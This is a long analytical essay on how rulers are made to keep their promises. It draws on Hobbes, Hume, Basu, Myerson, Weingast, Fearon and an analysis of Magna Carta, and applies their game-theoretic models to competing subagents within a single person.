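Hobbes argues that human beings need a single enforcer, so each person agrees with every other to give up his right to govern himself to one man or assembly, on condition that the other does the same. This sovereign can then use everyone's combined strength to frighten anyone who might break the peace.

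In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that the sovereign promises his subjects nothing. The people cannot make a contract with him as a single party, because they are not a single party until they have a sovereign. Separate contracts with each of them would be useless, because if one subject accused the sovereign of a breach and another denied it, no judge could settle the matter and they would be back to fighting. The majority chooses who will be sovereign. Those who voted against him must accept him or remain in the state of war, where anyone may kill them without injustice.

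### How a multitude becomes one person

Hobbes prepares for this step in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, where he describes how one party can act for another. The representative is the "actor," and whoever owns the representative's words and deeds is the "author." A guardian can represent a child, and an overseer can represent a bridge, even though a bridge cannot authorize anyone. A multitude becomes one person when every member authorizes the same representative. The members are one only in sharing that representative, and they remain as many and as different as before.

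Hobbes's argument implies that Work, Health and Family can form a single agent without ever wanting the same things, if one representative decides for all three and each has to accept the decision as its own. Without that representative, they would be three agents sharing a body. This is the strongest argument in political theory that a composite agent needs a ruling part. Korsgaard also asked what makes an act belong to the whole, but her answer was the constitution, while Hobbes's was a particular representative who acts for it.

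Hobbes denies that a group can serve as the representative if each member has a veto. Such a group will often be "a mute person," unable to act when the matter is most important, especially in war. Wentworth's pizza committee, whose members also have vetoes, keeps whichever topping it already has, which is harmless. But if a person made of three such parts wakes with chest pains in the week of a deadline, and the part called Work can veto a trip to the hospital, all three parts may die.

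Hobbes allows the representative to be an assembly, provided that the majority's voice counts as the voice of all. He reasons that opposing votes cancel out, so if five members vote no and three vote yes, two noes remain unopposed. An evenly split assembly may be unable to act.

This concession weakens his case for a ruling part. The members of an assembly disagree as other people do, so only its voting rule can unite it. If a rule can unite an assembly, it might also unite three subagents without putting any of them in charge. But cancelling opposing votes works only for yes-or-no questions, because with three options majorities can contradict one another.

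Hobbes preferred a king to an assembly, partly because a monarch "cannot disagree with himself," whereas an assembly can disagree so badly that it starts a civil war (chapter 19, *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*). But if a person is made of subagents, a king's subagents can disagree with each other too.

### Why the sovereign can have no limits

In chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*, Hobbes infers that a sovereign is never subject to his own laws. Because he makes the laws, he can free himself at any moment by repealing them, and someone bound only to himself "is not bound." For a similar reason, Elster did not count a mere resolution as precommitment.

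Hobbes also thinks that self-binding is dangerous when it does work. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he gives the example of the Athenians, who forbade themselves, on pain of death, to propose a new war for the island of Salamis. Solon got around the law by spreading a rumour that he was mad and then putting the proposal to a crowd in verse. Hobbes says that if he hadn't, Athens would have had an enemy permanently at its gates.

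Hobbes argues that a law binding the sovereign would need a judge with the power to punish him. That judge would be a new sovereign, who would need a third to restrain him, and so on without end. So a king whose power others can limit is not sovereign. The kings of Sparta led its armies, but Hobbes considers the ephors, the magistrates who could restrain them, to have been sovereign. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he again argues that anyone who wants to reduce the sovereign's power must submit to a greater power that can reduce it.

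Hobbes also rejects splitting the power among several holders, because each part of it depends on the rest. Judges need soldiers to enforce their sentences, and an army can't be kept without taxes. In a mixed monarchy, one assembly grants the taxes, a king commands, and new laws need the consent of the king, that assembly and a second one. Hobbes considers this arrangement three factions rather than a state. He blames the English civil war on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared the sovereign power.

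Hobbes describes this disorder in terms of the human body and mind. He mentions the doctrine that a man has three souls, which recalls Plato, and compares a mixed monarchy to a man with two other men growing out of his sides. These comparisons assume that a healthy person has one soul in control, so they cannot help show that a mind needs a single ruler.

### Who makes the enforcer punish?

Suppose Work, Health and Family put a fourth subagent, the Planner, in charge of the timetable. The Planner can take hours away from any part that breaks the agreement. But it has its own aims and may not want to use this power as the others intended.

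If punishing a breach lowers the Planner's payoff by 1, perhaps because it leads to an evening of inner turmoil, and brings no benefit, the Planner will let the breach pass. Once the other parts notice, the fine will stop deterring them. If the Planner instead keeps the hours it takes, it has a reason to fine everybody. It might take 3 from each part every week, whatever the part has done. When Family keeps the deal, Work then gets 0 for keeping it and 2 for breaking it. When Family breaks the deal, Work gets −3 for keeping it and −2 for breaking it. Work still gains 2 by breaking the deal in the first case and 1 in the second, the same as without an enforcer. A fine deters only if parts that keep the deal escape it, so the enforcer needs a reason to spare them as well as a reason to punish those that break it.

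Hobbes's partial answer is that a king cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak, so his private interest is close to the public one. This gives him good reason not to ruin everybody, but little reason to spare any particular subject. Hobbes admits that a monarch may take everything a man owns to enrich a favourite, which he calls "a great and inevitable inconvenience," though he adds that assemblies do the same.

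Hobbes ultimately relies on the claim that the worst a sovereign does is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war. Even if this is true, it shows only that an unlimited sovereign is better than no government. To prove that an unlimited sovereign is better than a limited one, Hobbes must also show that limits lead to war.

Hobbes's own account of kings gives some reason for doubt. Kings have no common power above them, and they face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies abroad. Yet Hobbes grants that their subjects escape the misery of the state of war, because the kings protect their industry. So parties without a common enforcer can sometimes live tolerably, at least if each can guard its own territory. Family may not be able to guard its evenings this way, because all three subagents must act through the same body.

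### What the enforcer's power rests on

Hobbes holds that covenants without a sword are only words, but a covenant also creates the sovereign who is supposed to enforce them. If people cannot keep their promises without a sovereign, they would seem unable to keep the promise that creates one. In the notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018*, the lecturer finds it strange that Hobbes barely explains how the words of this covenant turn into actual force.

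The philosopher Jean Hampton, whose reading of Hobbes is the subject of *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012), found a fundamental flaw in Hobbes's argument that subjects must hand over all their rights. Hobbes says that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, so his subjects must keep judging whether obedience is safe. The ruler therefore stays in power only while enough of them decide to obey, which means they have in effect lent him their power. Hampton thought that people could set up such a ruler without first being able to keep promises, because once most people expect the others to obey a certain person, each of them has a reason to obey too.

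David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he observed that the governed always have more force than those who govern them, so every government rests on opinion, even a military despotism. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his guards by their beliefs. In *Essays, Moral, Political and Literary*, Hume also gives a simpler account of where a ruler's power comes from. He suggests that early chieftains stepped in during emergencies, that people found this useful, and that obeying slowly became a habit. He called the people's acquiescence voluntary and "therefore precarious." In *On Government*, he concluded that no constitution can make authority complete, and that perhaps none should.

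Like Hume's emperor, the Planner cannot enforce anything alone. It can get the person out of the chair at six on Thursday only if Health and Family also support getting up. If they stop following it, it has no more power than any other part.

In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, the economist Kaushik Basu develops Hume's idea with game theory. He asks why drivers keep to the speed limit. They fear a fine from the traffic police, who impose it because they fear punishment from their superiors. But the superiors also act on what they expect others to do. Everyone's power in the system depends on other people's beliefs. For Basu, a law is a focal point, which changes behaviour by changing what people expect of one another.

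A leader can still be useful on this view. Basu describes soldiers who suddenly must choose which of ten hills to climb, with no time to discuss it, and who will win only if they all climb the same one. If they have chosen a commander in advance, each climbs the hill the commander names because each expects the rest to do so. The commander need not be stronger than anyone else. Basu also holds, against Hobbes, that people sometimes do better with several leaders who restrain one another.

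Power that rests on expectations can be hard to remove. Basu imagines a tyrant whom all ten million citizens want to depose. A protest by one million would be enough, and the tyrant can jail only ten people. If he arrested protesters at random, each of a million would run a risk of 1 in 100,000, and most would take it. But suppose he ranks the citizens and announces that he will jail the ten highest-ranked people who protest. The top ten stay at home. The next ten expect this, realize that they would be jailed instead, and stay at home too. The same reasoning continues down the list until no one protests. The tyrant's scheme depends on citizens following a very long chain of reasoning about one another, and on jailers continuing to obey. Basu concludes that before a leader takes office, people need a constitution that blocks such moves.

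### When the judging is shared

Hobbes can accept that power depends on obedience and still insist that a limit on the ruler needs a judge, who would then be the ruler. His regress assumes that each judge stands above the last, but judges could instead judge one another. Suppose that Work, Health and Family each have a duty to punish breaches by the others, and that neglecting this duty is itself a breach. A part loses 1 by punishing and 3 by failing to punish, because the others then punish it. Each part is therefore better off by 2 if it does its duty, and no part stands above the others. As in Basu's account of the police, the arrangement works only while each part expects the others to punish breaches. If they all expect breaches to go unpunished, none has a reason to start punishing.

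The circle also requires them to agree on what counts as a breach. Suppose Work takes Thursday evening and claims an emergency, which the agreement allows. Health accepts the excuse, but Family doesn't. Family punishes Health for failing in its duty, and Health treats this as an unprovoked attack. Even when all three are honest, they can start the kind of quarrel Hobbes feared, with no judge to settle it.

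The three could settle such cases by a vote. Hobbes would then say that the three together are the sovereign and, correctly, that nothing protects Health if Work and Family always vote against it. But this sovereign is an assembly of all the parts, with no single set of preferences behind its decisions. Even if Hobbes is right that disputes must end somewhere, it follows only that the agent needs a final procedure, which it can have without a ruling part or goal.

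The agent could also divide the judging by subject. Family might have the last word on whether Work has exceeded its hours, Health on whether Family has cut into sleep, and Work on whether Health has taken time from a deadline. Hobbes's claim that whoever can bind can also release is true of a party that judges itself, but here only Family can excuse Work. The regress also stops, because Family's ruling is final, and Family doesn't gain unlimited power because it has the last word only on that question.

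Hobbes's case for a single enforcer depends on his claim that the powers of government are inseparable. He shows only that the holders of these powers need one another, as the judge needs the general and the general needs the taxes. He expects this dependence to end in deadlock, and sometimes it will. But it also keeps any of them from acting alone, while putting all the power in one place gives the parts a reason to fight for control of it.

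Hobbes's argument is harder to answer where the judges' authority overlaps. He points out that whoever decides what is a sin also decides, in effect, what is against the law, so a church with its own authority gives every subject two masters. Similarly, if the person loses sleep the night before a deadline, both Health and Work may claim the right to decide whether this was allowed. Neither can settle the matter by its own ruling, because neither has more reason than the other to give way. Judges who share power therefore need a common understanding of where each one's authority ends, even though the regress does not prove that someone must rule without limits.

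Hobbes also assumed that a ruler can only lose by having a judge over him. But a ruler who depends on soldiers must convince them that he will reward them after victory, and they have little reason to believe him if nobody can hold him to it.

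## Why a ruler gains by being answerable to its supporters

A leader whom nobody can hold to his word, like Hobbes's sovereign, will struggle to recruit soldiers, because he may keep their reward for himself after the victory. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) modeled this problem mathematically and concluded that a leader gains by giving his supporters the means to bring him down. In antiquity, Xenophon had a similar idea. He thought Cyrus the Great had founded the Persian Empire on a reputation for rewarding his captains generously after a victory.

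### The price of a captain

Myerson imagines an island whose ruler collects an income R each year. Challengers turn up at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and the ruler must defeat each one to stay in power. Both sides rely on captains, who might lead soldiers or, in an election, deliver the votes of a district. If the ruler has n captains and the challenger has m, the ruler wins with probability

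p = nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ).

The exponent s measures how much the number of captains on a side affects its chance of winning. With s = 1.5, a side with twice as many captains wins about 74 percent of the time. Each captain loses c in a battle, whether or not their side wins. Everyone discounts the future at a yearly rate r, and a high discount rate has the same effect as a low discount factor.

The ruler promises each captain an income y for as long as he stays in power. An income of y that lasts until the next challenge is worth y/(r + λ) today. If y is only just high enough to make captains fight, they expect to break even in every later battle too, so the prize for winning this one is simply y/(r + λ). A captain gets it with probability p, and fights if that covers the cost:

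p × y/(r + λ) ≥ c, or y ≥ c(r + λ)/p.

In Myerson's example, R = 90, c = 5, r = 0.05, λ = 0.2 and s = 1.5, so a challenger comes every five years on average. p is 1/2 against a rival of equal size, so the lowest wage that works is 5 × 0.25/0.5 = 2.5. The wages paid until the next challenge are worth 10, so a 1/2 chance of receiving them just covers the cost of 5.

The ruler keeps R − ny a year. He loses power at an average rate of λ(1 − p), so at a quiet moment his position is worth

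V = (R − ny)/(r + λ(1 − p)).

### Promises that nobody else can check

Myerson calls a leader *absolute* if he deals with each captain separately and the others never hear about it when he cheats one. If cheating had no consequences at all, he could recruit nobody, so Myerson assumes that a cheated captain at least stops fighting for him. The rest notice nothing and carry on at the same wage. The leader's promise to n captains is then credible only if he could not do better by paying a smaller number, k:

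V(n) ≥ V(k) for every k below n, with the wage unchanged.

Suppose the leader and each of his rivals have 14 captains. If he pays all of his, he keeps 55 a year and his position is worth 55/0.15, or about 367. If he quietly drops three, he keeps 62.5 a year, and although his chance of winning the next battle falls from 50 to 41 percent, his position is worth about 372. So he will drop them, and captains who can work this out will not believe his promise.

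The temptation disappears when the last captain is worth his wage to the leader. If the two sides are equal, one more captain raises the chance of winning by about s/(4n), or 0.375/n. The yearly risk of losing power falls by 0.2 times that amount, so the captain is worth 0.075V/n a year. With 12 captains, V is 400 and the last captain is worth 0.075 × 400/12, which is exactly his wage of 2.5. An absolute leader facing equal rivals can therefore keep up to 12 captains.

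### The court

Now suppose that the captains meet regularly at the leader's court, where each learns how he has treated the others. Even an empty seat may tell them something. If he cheats one captain, they all stop trusting him, and he has no reason to go on paying any of them. He then enjoys the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and defeats him. This is worth R/(r + λ) = 90/0.25 = 360, so he keeps his word as long as

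(90 − 2.5n)/0.15 ≥ 360, or n ≤ 14.4.

With 14 captains, honesty is worth 367 to the leader and cheating at most 360, because the leader can no longer get 372 by quietly dropping three captains. The captains also have no reason to complain falsely, since a complaint would destroy their place at a trustworthy leader's court, which is worth 10 to each of them. A captain who has already lost his pay loses nothing by complaining.

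Myerson calls this court *weak* because it can only leave the leader without help when the next challenger comes. He finds it strange to assume that no one would challenge the leader sooner, once everyone at court knew he was defenceless. In a *strong* court, a loss of confidence brings on a challenge at once, which makes the leader's position worthless. A leader facing that threat will keep any promise that leaves him some income. The limit is 36 captains, who at 2.5 each would use up the whole income of 90.

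A leader can gain by committing himself to a larger force, even though he has to pay for it. If his rivals have 12 captains, committing himself to 20 instead of 12 raises his chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent. Because captains on a stronger side are more likely to collect their reward, each will fight for 1.83 instead of 2.5. On the eve of battle, his prospects are worth 321, compared with 200 if he has only 12 captains. An absolute leader cannot get this advantage, because the captains know that he would gain by trimming the force once in power.

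His rivals can use the same method, however. Myerson therefore looks for a *negotiation-proof* size, one that a leader bargaining with his followers before a battle would choose if all his rivals had chosen it too. For s below 2 it is

m = Rs/[c(4r + 2λ + sλ)],

which comes to 135/4.5 = 30 in the example. The captains receive 75 of the 90, and the leader's position is worth only 100. A weak court could not hold him to this bargain, because he would gain 260 by breaking it. In fact, against rivals with 30 captains, a leader without a strong court can recruit nobody. Myerson shows that this holds whenever s is above about 0.76, so it does not depend on the particular numbers.

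A strong court gives a leader an advantage over rivals, but a ruler's position is worth less when every leader has one. It would be worth 400 if every leader were absolute and had 12 captains, and a quarter of that if every leader had a strong court and 30 captains. A leader still accepts a strong court because he would otherwise lose to competitors who had one.

### When the captains share equally

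A court that can make the leader pay 2.5 could perhaps make him pay more. In the negotiation-proof equilibrium, the court makes the leader keep his bargain, but the captains only break even on the eve of battle. Myerson thinks the terms depend on what the courtiers expect of one another. In his main case, the leader persuades them to adopt the expectations that suit him best.

At the opposite extreme is an oligarchy, in which the leader is one of the active supporters and they all share the revenue equally. Each recruit takes a full share, whereas a monarch has to offer only the lowest wage that supporters will accept, so the founding members prefer a smaller group. In the example, oligarchies competing with one another have 18 members. Against a monarch with 30 captains, oligarchs would choose to have 22 members, although they would then win only about 39 percent of the time. If challenges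 came no more than once in twenty years on average, the equilibrium size of an oligarchy would shrink to zero, because the members would always want to be fewer than their rivals.

Equal sharing is fairer to the members, but it gives them a reason to keep others out. Myerson suggests this is why some Enlightenment philosophers thought equality before the law fit better with a strong monarchy than with aristocratic institutions.

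### Personal constitutions

Myerson uses the term *personal constitution* for the rules a leader must follow to keep his supporters' trust. Even an autocrat with no written constitution has a personal one. These rules are more basic than any written constitution, because written rules depend on officials to enforce them, and those officials need supporters too. A leader will respect a written limit if his supporters would react to his breaking it as they would to his cheating one of them.

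Supporters are more likely to turn against a leader for breaking the constitution if he won them over while publicly obeying it. In a new democracy, the leading politicians may have built their following through private violence or stolen public money. Their supporters will not be shocked if they carry on, so these politicians have little to fear from breaking the new constitution. Myerson infers that a new democracy has better prospects if other leaders have a chance to build different reputations, for example in regional governments.

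All this depends on shared expectations, as law does in Basu's account. Captains who expect the others to stay away will stay away themselves. A leader with six captains could not persuade them to fight rivals with 30, even by giving the six all the revenue, because they would so rarely win.

### Bribes, threats and voting rules

In later work, Myerson applied the same reasoning to investors, who may avoid a country whose ruler could seize their property at no political risk. Taxpayers similarly worry that a ruler may announce a low tax and then take more once they have produced something. Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, asks when a legislature can prevent this if the ruler can bribe its members or use force against them.

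In Bandeira's model, if a ruler tries to raise the tax after the fact, the citizens remove him from office at the end of the period, along with every legislator who voted for the increase. This may not stop him, since an impatient ruler will take everything now and accept the loss of office. So someone has to block the increase before it happens. The legislators don't care about the taxpayers, but those who vote against the ruler have a chance of replacing him, so he must pay legislators at least what that chance is worth for their support.

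Suppose there are ten legislators, and count the present value of taking over the ruler's office as 1.

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Bribe for each vote | Total bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1/10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 3 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A stricter voting rule makes bribery more expensive, both because the ruler needs more votes and because each opponent has fewer competitors for his job. But it also makes repression easier. Under unanimity, one legislator can block the tax, and the ruler only has to get rid of that one. Bandeira concludes that a credible constitution needs a voting rule that is neither too lax nor too strict, and a legislature large enough that neither bribery nor repression is worthwhile. A ruler will choose such a constitution voluntarily, because people who trust the announced tax produce more and he can collect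 more from them.

Enough of the legislators must also be strong, meaning that they could plausibly replace the ruler and that he cannot remove them without harming himself. A parliament full of his clients is no obstacle, however large it is. Voting generally has to be open too. Secret ballots protect the ruler's opponents from him, but they also let legislators take his bribes without being punished by citizens, so a legislator who expects the increase to pass anyway has little reason to refuse a bribe.

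Myerson sees the court mainly as a way to spread news of a breach. Bandeira assumes that everyone will learn of the breach and asks who would gain by stopping it. The two accounts are compatible, but Bandeira's is more demanding because it requires several people who want the ruler's job and have a real chance of getting it.

### A dominant subagent

Suppose Work runs the person's timetable and has a deadline every month. To meet it, Work needs Health to put up with short nights and Family to give up some evenings. It promises each of them time off afterwards, which would more than make up for their help. Work gains 10 if both help, 6 if only one does and nothing if neither does. It loses 3 for each one it gives time off, and its discount factor is 0.7 a month.

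If Work keeps both promises, it gives up 6 now and gains a net 4 in every later month. Those later gains are worth 4 × 0.7/0.3, or 9.3, so keeping both promises leaves Work with 3.3. If Work cheats Health and Family doesn't notice, Work gives up only 3 now and gains 3 in every later month with Family's help. Those later gains are worth 7, so cheating leaves Work with 4. Work therefore prefers to cheat. Health foresees this and refuses to help, so Work has only Family's help. Before the first deadline, that arrangement is worth 3/0.3, or 10, to Work.

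If Health and Family tell each other about any breach, and both refuse to help after one, Work can no longer cheat one and keep the other's help. If it cheats, its best option is to break its promises to both and receive no more help, which leaves it with 0 instead of 3.3. So it keeps its promises, both of them help, and the arrangement is worth 4/0.3 = 13.3 to Work, which is 3.3 more than when it could cheat one of them unnoticed.

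A person's parts cannot literally meet as Myerson's captains do at court, but a weekly review of everything promised and everything delivered could serve the same purpose. Without it, someone who feels the missing sleep only at the gym and the missed dinners only at home may never connect the two.

### When the ruler stops needing help

The arrangement collapses if Work can meet its deadlines alone. With coffee and takeaway meals, Work might gain the full 10 without help, and it would then lose nothing if Health and Family carried out a threat to withdraw together.

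Myerson's weak court fails in the same way. Against equal rivals, the largest force it can support is Rλ/[4c(r + λ)²]. This force at first grows as challenges become rarer, because captains who seldom fight cost less. It reaches 22.5 with one challenge every twenty years, but falls to only 1.7 with one every thousand years, because the ruler then has so little to fear from facing the next challenger alone. A strong court avoids this weakness if its supporters have the power to bring on a challenge themselves.

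Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, think that the allies' power to overthrow a ruler matters more than the shared expectations Myerson emphasizes. Suppose a government needs the backing of people who hold 60 percent of the power in a country. Even if everyone outside the ruling coalition supports a challenger, they hold only 40 percent, so the challenger needs another 20 percent from the ruler's allies. If the ruler personally holds 10 percent, his allies hold 50, and two-fifths of them must defect. If he holds 30 percent, two-thirds must defect, and as his share approaches 40 percent, nearly all of them must. As the ruler's share grows, a rebellion becomes less likely to succeed, so he has less reason to keep his word.

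Boix and Svolik's main example is the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political committee. After the purges of 1936–38, Stalin was too powerful for his colleagues to remove. The committee's formal rules hardly changed, but a handful of men whom Stalin picked now made the decisions at informal meetings, often late at night. Between 1950 and 1952, when Stalin's health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, the same men met about forty times a year without him and followed regular procedures. This supports their argument, because the rules took effect again when the balance of power shifted.

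Myerson treats tyrants like Stalin as exceptions who rose because their early supporters misjudged them. That may be true, but it doesn't help supporters who have already made the mistake. A ruler who gains by being answerable while he is weak may gain by escaping that accountability once he is strong, so early supporters need some reason to think he won't be able to.

Giving supporters more power also endangers the ruler. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, call this the threat-enhancing effect, because people who can punish a ruler for breaking a promise can often overthrow one who has kept it. The Kurdish militia in northern Iraq could punish Baghdad for breaking its promises of regional autonomy, but it also helped the Kurds become effectively independent when the central government was weak. The risk to rulers is considerable. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in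 *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

The court also protects only its members. Myerson notes that a leader can cheat people his courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. If Work needed only Health to meet its deadlines, it could keep every promise to Health and still take all of Family's evenings.

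## How those bound by a rule can enforce it themselves

A ruler who keeps every promise to his captains can still rob the people outside his court, unless somebody else has a reason to defend them. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argued that officials respect citizens' rights when it is in their interest, which it is when citizens would resist a breach together. Joint resistance is hard to organize because a breach may hurt some citizens and benefit others.

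### Farmers and merchants

A simplified version of Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups, farmers and merchants. The farmers lose 4 if the ruler takes their land. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds. The seizure fails only if both groups resist, and the ruler then loses 2. The table gives the farmers' payoff first and the merchants' second.

| Ruler seizes the farmers' land | Merchants stay out | Merchants resist |
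|---|---|---|
| Farmers give in | −4, 0 | −4, −1 |
| Farmers resist | −5, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the ruler attacked both groups at once, each could avoid losing 4 by giving up 1 to resist, provided the other resisted too. He is safer attacking only one group, such as the farmers. Whatever the farmers do, the merchants are better off by 1 if they stay out. The farmers foresee this and give in, because resisting alone would only raise their loss from 4 to 5. The ruler can make the merchants even less willing to help by giving them part of the land.

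Now suppose that the three face each other every year. Both groups resist any seizure, whichever of them is the victim, but if either group ever fails to join in, neither resists again and the ruler takes 4 from each of them every year. Merchants who stay out save 1 now and lose 4 in every later year, so they do better to help when

4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2.

The ruler then expects to lose 2 by seizing anything, so he leaves both groups alone and nobody has to resist. Bribing the merchants to stay out raises the threshold. If the bribe is *b*, they help only when δ is at least (1 + *b*)/(5 + *b*), which is 1/3 for a bribe of 1 and 1/2 for a bribe of 3. The merchants can be indifferent to the farmers and still help them, because they will need the farmers' help if the ruler turns on them next.

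Patience doesn't guarantee the better outcome, even with a threshold as low as 0.2, just as it didn't in the weekly game between Work and Family. Both groups giving in every year while the ruler robs them is also an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, he robs the farmers every year and leaves the merchants alone, and the merchants have no reason to help because they don't expect to be next.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

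Suppose the ruler imposes a new tax on land instead of seizing it. The farmers call it robbery, but the merchants may consider it an ordinary tax. If the farmers would lose 4 to the tax and 1 by resisting, resistance is worthwhile only if they think there is at least a one-in-four chance that the merchants will join in. A written rule that forbids new taxes without an assembly's consent can raise that chance, because each group can expect the other to recognize the same breach. The rule acts as a focal point, like the law in Basu's account of the traffic police.

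Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, apply the same idea to communities without a central enforcer. Members can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, but they have to agree on what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the community needs an institution to decide this, and that its rules must be clear, stable, open and general enough for people to coordinate on them.

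The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in his essay "Why a Constitution?" (1989) that a constitution is a convention rather than a contract. A contract needs someone to enforce it, whereas a convention, such as driving on the right, lasts because each person is better off following it as long as the others do. People who would have preferred a different constitution go along with the one they have because getting everyone to switch would be hard.

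This explains why a people keeps one constitution when others might have served as well. It explains less well why the merchants defend the farmers. A driver who switches to the other side of the road alone is likely to crash. Merchants who desert the farmers come out ahead that year, so their only reason to help is what they expect to happen in later years.

### Elections as an alarm

In the game, everyone sees what the ruler does. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, extended it to any number of citizens and then dropped this assumption. In his model, the ruler has a revenue of *v* each year and gives each citizen a share *x*. Protesting costs *c*, and enough protesters can remove the ruler. As with the farmers and merchants, everyone protests if the ruler cheats anyone, and a single failure to do so ends the arrangement. It can last if

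*x* ≥ *c*(1 − δ)/δ for every citizen, and the shares add up to no more than δ*v*.

With *c* = 1 and *x* = 4, the first condition again gives a threshold of 0.2. The second condition concerns the ruler, who can always take the whole revenue for one year and then lose office. With a discount factor of 0.9, he will do this if the citizens leave him less than a tenth of the revenue each year. So an agreement can also fail because it leaves the ruler too little.

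If each citizen sees only his own share, the ruler can cheat people one at a time. A victim could alert the others by protesting, but in a large country a lone protester may go unnoticed. Fearon shows that if a protest goes unnoticed unless at least two people join it, the citizens get nothing in any equilibrium without protests.

Elections solve this problem. Everyone can see whether the ruler has held an election on the appointed day, so the citizens can coordinate a rebellion if he cancels it. The vote count then makes public what each citizen knows privately about how the ruler has treated him. In Fearon's simplest version, the ruler must step down unless every citizen votes for him, and he faces a rebellion if he refuses. If he needs only a majority of the votes, he can satisfy a majority and give the other citizens nothing, although he may choose a different majority each year.

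Fearon thinks earlier theories of democracy left a puzzle. If people can force a ruler to hold elections by threatening to rebel, why don't they just threaten to rebel when he governs badly? He answers that they can coordinate a rebellion more easily when a ruler cancels an election than when he governs badly. Elections also prevent some pointless revolts. Citizens who judge a ruler by their own prosperity may mistake a bad harvest for theft, and without elections they would sometimes have to rebel in bad years to deter him from stealing.

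### The officials who carry out orders

Many states have constitutions that don't affect how their rulers behave. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, by the economists Yadira González de Lara, Avner Greif and Saumitra Jha, argues that this is a reason to look beyond citizens at large for enforcement, and that history points to the administrators a ruler needs to carry out his policies. A king who wants an unlawful tax needs collectors, and they can stop him without a revolution by refusing to collect it. The paper suggests that reformers pay more attention to who holds administrative power. Administrators should have reasons to check abuses by the ruler and by one another, and their interests should match those of society, because officials strong enough to resist a ruler can also exploit the public.

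In *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) argue that an official might refuse an unlawful order because he expects a law-abiding successor not to enforce what the present ruler did unlawfully. Suppose a ruler offers a clerk a confiscated farm worth 10 for arranging the confiscation, which exposes the clerk to risks he considers as bad as losing 6. If the next government would return the farm to its owner, the clerk should accept only if he thinks the ruler has at least a 60 percent chance of staying in power. Each refusal lowers that chance, which makes it easier for other clerks to refuse. But if clerks expect the ruler to stay in power, they will obey and so help him stay.

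### Two versions of Magna Carta

King John of England taxed his barons heavily to pay for two failed wars in France. In 1215 they rebelled, took London and made him accept Magna Carta, a charter of 63 chapters that limited his power over taxes, courts and property. About 90 days later the two sides were at war again. John died the next year. The government of his young son, Henry III, reissued the charter in revised form, and the version of 1225 lasted.

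Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, explain the difference with three conditions drawn from Weingast and others. The limits on the ruler must be clear and public, the ruler and the people who bargain with him must both gain from the agreement, and the agreement must benefit every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

The charter of 1215 met only the last of these, because it offered something to barons, knights, clergy and the city of London, and many of its protections covered all free men. But it called for the abolition of "evil customs" in the royal forests without defining them. John also had to return any property he had taken "unjustly." A court of 25 barons, chosen by the rebels, would decide which property that was and could seize John's own if he disobeyed. Few copies of the charter reached the counties. John had agreed to it only because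 the barons held his capital, and Pope Innocent III annulled it for that reason. In Fearon's terms, the barons had left John with so little that he preferred to fight.

Henry's government dropped the baronial court and the clauses on seized property, wrote a separate Charter of the Forest with more precise rules, and ordered officials to read the texts aloud in the county courts. In 1225 Henry needed an army to defend his remaining lands in France, and the barons agreed to pay for it if he reissued the charters under his own seal. The charter that lasted therefore had no body to enforce it. Hobbes would have called the 25 barons the real sovereign, and John seems to have seen them much the same way.

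Between 1215 and 1225 the charter's wording changed, but John also died and the rebels came close to defeat. Leeson and Suarez reject one rival explanation, that the nobleman who governed for the young Henry protected the charter because it favoured nobles. They point out that his version removed the clauses that had helped nobles most at the king's expense. One charter is thin evidence for a general theory, and its success was only relative, since by 1264 Henry was at war with his barons again.

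Leeson and Suarez mention another charter, which shows what can happen to people whom nobody else has a stake in defending. In 1201 John confirmed the right of England's Jews to hold land and to live and move freely in the kingdom, but in 1290 Edward I expelled them. The barons had asked for the expulsion in return for consenting to a new tax, whereas the merchants in the game merely stay out of it.

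### Resistance in the laboratory

Experiments can hold constant conditions that change together in history. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) reports an experiment on Weingast's game with 522 participants at universities in the United States and Australia. Each group had one leader and two responders. If the leader left both responders alone, the leader earned 6 and they earned 8 each. If the leader successfully robbed one of them, the leader earned 8, the victim 2, and the bystander, who received part of the gain, 9. Resisting cost 1. If both responders resisted, they earned 7 each and the leader got nothing. The instructions avoided words like "victim" and "resist," and participants received real money based on their results.

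Some participants met new partners every round. Others stayed in the same group for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or until the roll of an eight-sided die ended the group's play. In some sessions, after the leader had acted, each responder could send the other a message saying whether he or she intended to resist. The leader couldn't see these messages, and responders didn't have to do what they had said. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when participants were still learning the game.

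| How long groups stayed together | Rounds with a breach, no messages | Rounds with a breach, messages | Breaches against one responder that both resisted, no messages | The same, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
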